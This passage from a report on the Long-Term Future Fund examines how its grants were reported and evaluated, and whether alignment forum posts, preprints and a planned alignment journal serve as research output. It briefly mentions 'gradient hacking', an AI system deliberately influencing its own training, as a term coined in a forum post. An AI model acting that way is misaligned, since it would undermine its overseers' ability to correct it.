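For a while, outsiders could do some of the checking by reading the fund's write-ups. One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 announcement called the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour. The commenter also warned that if Habryka had to defend all 14 of his write-ups against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments, nobody would want to write such reports again. Habryka said he was quite happy with the reception, but the November 2019 write-ups were much shorter. He said this was due to a lack of time while the committee dealt with restructuring and fundraising.

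By May 2021 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund were showing every report to the grantees before publishing it. They could also make anonymous grants, or refer an applicant to a private donor if the applicant could not accept public reporting. This protects people with good reasons for privacy, but nobody can repeat Sempere's searches for a researcher whose name is not published. The reports also slowed down, and *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) was still announcing grants from February 2022.

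Some later publications were about how grants were selected. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of applications that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what more money would buy. The fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) reports some results, though the managers chose which ones to mention. One entry, on a $40,000 grant to Logan Smith, notes that his work closely resembled research that the AI company Anthropic later published, and that Anthropic seems to have hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on the same technique. Hiring is better evidence than a testimonial, since a company with its own experts was willing to pay for these people's work.

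The fund also collected reports that it did not publish. Sempere mentioned in 2021 that grantees sent reviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the discussion of the video game, a manager explained that grantees signed an agreement and submitted a progress report every six months. The agreements often allowed the fund to reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. The manager was reluctant to do this unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand, but was much more willing if a grantee had spent the money on something else. The fund could also tie payments to agreed results, but this could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

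In 2024 the managers agreed that they owed the public more. One of them said the fund had commissioned some evaluations but had been unhappy with the results, and thought that finding a better way to evaluate grants should be a priority for the following six months. No evaluation of the fund's grantees seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Sempere's review therefore remains the main public attempt, covering 23 of more than 820 grants and about 2% of the money. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head said its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and gave this as the main reason a new team should not inherit the name.

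## Whether a forum post counts as research output

How much the fund's independent researchers produced depends partly on whether their forum posts count. Researchers publish mainly to record a result, have it checked, reach readers and earn credit. A journal article can serve all these purposes. Forum posts and preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers put online without waiting for peer review, serve some of them well and others badly. Many AI preprints appear on arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them.

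| | Forum post | arXiv preprint | Peer-reviewed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Public at once, but the author can edit it later | Public within days, and the server keeps every version | A fixed final text, often months after submission |
| Check | Whoever chooses to comment | Nobody has to check it | A few reviewers whom an editor or committee picked |
| Readers | Karma and the front page, mostly within the community | Subject listings, searches and social media | The journal's or conference's choice of what to accept |
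| Credit | Reputation among alignment researchers, and sometimes a grant | Citations and a claim to have been first | Citations, plus credit towards degrees, jobs and promotion |

Posts work fairly well as a record. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) credits a LessWrong post from October 2019 with coining the term "gradient hacking", the idea that an AI system might deliberately influence its own training. The post was still cited seven years later, though by people working on the same problems.

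### Who publishes where

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith et al., 2022) counted 2,138 items on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv. This three-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the forum's share, because the researchers took their arXiv papers from an existing collection, extended it by hand, and suspected that they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to find the missing papers, and it picked out another 4,621. With these included, arXiv output grew about as fast as the forum's. But given one paper from the alignment collection and another that the collection cited, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so the counts don't show which venue carries more alignment research.

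Kirchner and colleagues grouped the texts into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Work on conceptual foundations, human values and AI governance tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. They describe the foundations cluster as deconfusion research, which Zhu's grantees and several of Habryka's were doing. Anyone who counts only papers will therefore miss more of these grantees' work than of an engineer's.

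The team assembled the study's dataset during the sixth AI Safety Camp and presented the results in both a forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, and a preprint.

### Speed and unfinished ideas

The Alignment Forum's developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal, but that a forum now looked more promising because it allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review. They were right about the speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world.

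For conceptual work, it may matter more that a post doesn't have to be finished. John Wentworth wrote in February 2021 that much of the writing on the two forums explores concepts and looks for the right way to frame a problem, and that this only works if readers tolerate missing details. Machine learning conferences are a poor fit for such work. In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, Adam Shimi named the mesa-optimisation paper and MIRI's work on logical induction as hard to publish in the usual venues. He also doubted that conference reviewers would look at a paper the way most alignment researchers would.

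One commenter replied that specialist journals in areas like health security had given them worse feedback than they got informally on AI safety ideas, including on the Alignment Forum. Shimi disagreed because he thought that forum comments rarely went as deep as a peer review, and that the best criticism was in private Google documents that other readers never saw. Both may have described their own experience accurately, since researchers with many contacts get more informal criticism than newcomers do.

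In 2019 an applicant to the fund argued more cautiously that researchers who take grants should write up their ideas for others. The applicant considered a forum post a step down from academic publication, good enough only because the community had fewer than 100 people and little specialisation. By 2022 the field's annual output on the forum and arXiv had grown from fewer than 20 items to more than 400, so this justification was much weaker.

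### Habryka on what journals do

Habryka gave his view of journals in the August 2019 report from EA Funds, while explaining a grant of $36,635 to Chris Chambers, a professor at Cardiff University. Chambers promotes Registered Reports, a format in which, before researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their proposed study and agrees to publish it. The journal can't reject the study for having a dull result, and the researchers can't quietly change which outcome they were testing. Habryka thought the format would improve clinical science if more journals offered it, but he was less keen on the grant than his colleagues and opposed making the format compulsory for all clinical trials.

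Habryka's main objection was that journals allocate readers' limited attention. A mathematics journal filled with true but trivial statements would be useless to mathematicians, who need to know which true statements are worth their time. He imagined a disease with 100 plausible treatments, each unlikely to work. At present, the failures end up in obscure journals, and a success would probably appear in a widely read one. If journals had to decide what to publish before the trials, all 100 treatments would look equally unpromising, and no major journal would publish any of them, even the one that worked.

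Habryka also thought journals should select for clarity. Under the rules for Registered Reports, reviewers of the finished paper check whether the authors followed their plan and whether the data support the conclusions. The rules do not mention how well the authors explain their work or its implications for theory, and he expected both to get worse as a result.

By this standard, a forum does part of a journal's job. Readers direct attention by voting on posts after they are published, so nobody has to guess in advance which ideas will matter. But no editor can require an author to rewrite a confusing post before others spend hours on it. Kirchner and colleagues concluded that the emphasis on speed had made the field's research hard for newcomers to navigate.

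### What votes and comments can check

Some philosophers have used the Condorcet jury theorem to argue for opening papers to many readers at once instead of sending them to a few reviewers. For example, if each reader judges a paper correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three readers will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

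The result reverses if each reader is right only 40% of the time, since a majority of 101 would then be right about 2% of the time. Readers could plausibly do that badly on a subtle technical claim. Forum voters also aren't independent, since they read the same authors and one another's comments. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. If most voters share a mistaken assumption, more votes will only make the mistake look better supported.

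Comments could correct this, but they often concern whether a line of research is worth pursuing at all. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the LessWrong team asked alignment researchers to take part in the site's annual review, in which users review and vote on older posts. That year's review covered posts from 2021, and users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that he had often complained about work that was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them. But he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements and say little about the details, which he wanted reviews to cover.

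Shah initially thought reviewers would need better judgement than the authors. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors, and Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. He already gave detailed feedback on papers in private, and thought doing it in public might take ten times as much work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

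The annual review lets researchers say what became of their work. In *Reviews (All Years)*, one researcher explains that a paper's main contribution was a set of negative results about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and that the team abandoned the subject a few months later. Journals seldom ask authors to look back on their own papers in this way.

### Three volunteers try peer review

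In 2021, Shimi, Joe Collman and one other person tried to find out how close a forum could get to peer review. The fund had paid Collman to study debate between AI systems. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi asked readers which Alignment Forum posts deserved a thorough review. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma, because flaws in popular posts do the most damage.

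The group reviewed one of Kokotajlo's own posts. He had asked what existing techniques could do with a trillion times more computing power, and described five systems somebody might build with it. If these scenarios were plausible, he argued, AI would probably transform the world by the time that much computing power was available.

In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Shimi reported that all three reviewers found the scenarios worrying and broadly agreed with this step of the argument. But Kokotajlo had not defended the premise that so much computing power could arrive soon, and without it his argument gave no reason to expect advanced AI any earlier. In response to critics, he had also edited the post to assume equally large increases in memory and bandwidth, which the reviewers thought made the premise almost impossible to satisfy.

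This review is more useful than a karma score because readers can see from it which step to doubt. Its weakness is that the premise rested on a long report by another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, which none of the three reviewers had studied in full. They said so and concluded that they could not really judge the post's implications. A journal editor would have tried to find a reviewer who knew Cotra's report well, but these three volunteers, who reviewed whatever readers suggested, had no such person to call on.

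Collman thought that early review could benefit research agendas, but worried that it might push researchers too strongly towards directions that are clear and easy to justify. This worry counts against Habryka's preference for clarity. The problem is serious for deconfusion research, which starts with ideas that researchers can't yet state clearly.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers and a critic later argued over what should count as output. Among the papers the camp had listed on the funding site Manifund, the critic found only two from 2022 or later. One was in a second-tier journal and the other in a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An organiser replied that forum posts should count too and pointed to an overview of about 50 research outputs from past camps. The organiser added that most of the safety research people now consider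 groundbreaking did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

The critic answered that, in areas people already care about, peer review is a basic check that work is "real", meaning new, well communicated and above some minimum quality. They thought interpretability was becoming one of these areas. The claim is limited to such areas, so it leaves open how to judge conceptual work that reviewers in established fields don't know how to assess.

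The organiser treated published papers only as a sanity check, because the camp trained newcomers and did not aim to publish in prestigious venues. A fall in papers, grants and jobs from one camp to the next would have been concerning. The critic's count looks concerning by that standard, though recent teams had had less time to publish.

Neither the critic nor the organiser had an assessment of the 50 outputs. The critic lacked the time and expertise to judge posts from so many areas, and the organiser was curious to hear what a reader would think of them. The critic did assess one post on a familiar topic and thought it slightly weaker than a project of their own, which had taken nine person-weeks and which they considered not quite good enough to publish. They guessed that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on the post, but a member of that team put it at 12 to 15, including the time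 beginners needed to learn the subject.

The critic and the organiser also clashed over an argument that sufficiently advanced AI could not be controlled. The critic thought it more than 90% likely to be crankery but found it too hard to read to be sure. The organiser objected to quick verdicts on outsiders' work but admitted sharing some posts that were too unpolished to guide readers through the reasoning. A referee would have had to work through the argument or send it back for a rewrite, but forum readers can stop reading, so an author may never learn whether the idea was wrong or only badly explained.

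### Turner and Wentworth

Alex Turner's and John Wentworth's public writing had helped them get their grants, and both later got criticism from the forums as well. When Shimi looked for an example of really useful feedback on the Alignment Forum, he chose a review by "John", most likely Wentworth, of one of Turner's papers. The review came from a special review process on LessWrong, not from the ordinary comments.

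Wentworth was one of the forum's most prolific authors. Kirchner and colleagues counted 57 texts by him in the foundations cluster alone, behind only Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94). Yet he did not think that ordinary discussion was enough for all of his posts. When Shimi asked for suggestions, Wentworth named five posts that he was confident about and invited people to try to shoot them down:

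- one on how to interpret probability distributions;
- one that he said captured all the key parts of what "abstraction" means;
- one on describing computer programs as networks of cause and effect;
- one arguing that an alignment scheme is either very limited or unsafe if it relies on people to use an AI safely or ask it the right questions;
- one that treats human values as a function of hidden variables in people's own models of the world.

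He wanted a post that had survived such an attack to have higher standing than one that hadn't faced it. He would also accept the objection that a post was true but useless, or that it framed the problem wrongly, because he was claiming more than that the proofs were correct. A mathematics referee could check the proofs, but judging the rest requires knowing what alignment researchers need the concept for.

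Wentworth's request is good evidence against treating all posts alike. He did much of his work in posts, yet he distinguished those that explored an idea from those that made a claim he was ready to defend, a difference that karma scores don't show.

### Readers outside the community

Posts reach few readers outside the forums. A commenter on *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment is doing and why* had heard academics who work on AI safety describe the two sites as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. Another commenter thought academics would struggle with the volume of posts just as forum users struggle with the academic literature. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer, they told him that the people they wanted to talk to already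 worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

The lack of outside readers can also lead to wasted work. Some language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from that field would probably notice this quickly, but forum readers who share the author's background might not.

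Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the people around AI safety form a single community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They discuss web forums and career advice under online community-building, and treat research separately. A post can serve as both community-building and research, but a reader who came to the field through the forums is not an independent judge of what appears there.

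A related complaint is about who receives grants. A commenter with experience in pandemic research and airborne disease was stunned by how little expertise the effective altruism movement had in that area. The commenter thought its funders looked for knowledge among "value-aligned" people, often friends or friends of friends, rather than among the leading experts. Someone from the fund asked which specific grants it should or should not have made, and the commenter offered to discuss them in private.

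The commenter had also said they knew nothing about the AI grants, so the comment is not evidence that the fund chose the wrong alignment researchers. The comparison is weaker for conceptual alignment work than for airborne disease, because conceptual alignment had few established experts outside the community in 2019 and airborne disease had many. The comparison applies better to interpretability or AI policy, where a fund could ask outside specialists.

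### A journal for alignment research

Shimi had proposed an alignment journal with open reviews and named reviewers. Several commenters thought it was too early. A new journal would have little prestige and could cut safety researchers off from mainstream AI. One commenter estimated that only about two great papers a year failed to get into the top AI journals, and would have waited until there were more than 20. Another thought it paradoxical to give academic prestige to work that people had chosen to do because academia neglected it.

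In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal for alignment research in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They wanted work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for machine learning conferences, and they expected to open submissions in April at the earliest. Their advisers include Marcus Hutter, who shared a first prize in a 2018 alignment contest.

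According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, informal venues rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. The journal's organisers therefore plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. Under one draft scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will also write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. When the organisers tried this at a conference, they saw very little of the conflict they had feared between authors and reviewers.

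They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for a review, since the research itself typically costs $50,000 to $200,000. A review at that price would have added 10% to the cost of one of the fund's $30,000 grants.

The journal won't replace the forums for every kind of work. When a commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, an organiser answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The organiser also saw no point in a journal that excluded important work, and asked for examples of philosophical papers it should accept. Until the editors decide whether to accept such work, the least finished ideas will probably stay on the forums.

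AI adds to the pressure on reviewers. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) relayed reports that the latest submission round for ACL, a computational linguistics conference, drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous round. The machine learning journal TMLR was receiving 500 submissions in about 19 days, compared with about 60 days in the past. Hullman argued that unreliable reviewing encourages people to submit sloppy papers because they might get lucky.

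Venues have responded differently to language models. Transformer reports that ICML, another large machine learning conference, has condemned reviewers who hand their work to ChatGPT. The alignment journal's organisers plan to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, while holding them responsible for the result. They may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which costs $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour.

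Reviewers can also assess a post that no journal has published. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, asked in its *Team Discussion* (2026) whether it should still evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning improves with more computing power. Ord had drawn a chain of numerical conclusions from charts with some of the numbers removed, and an outside expert could check each step.
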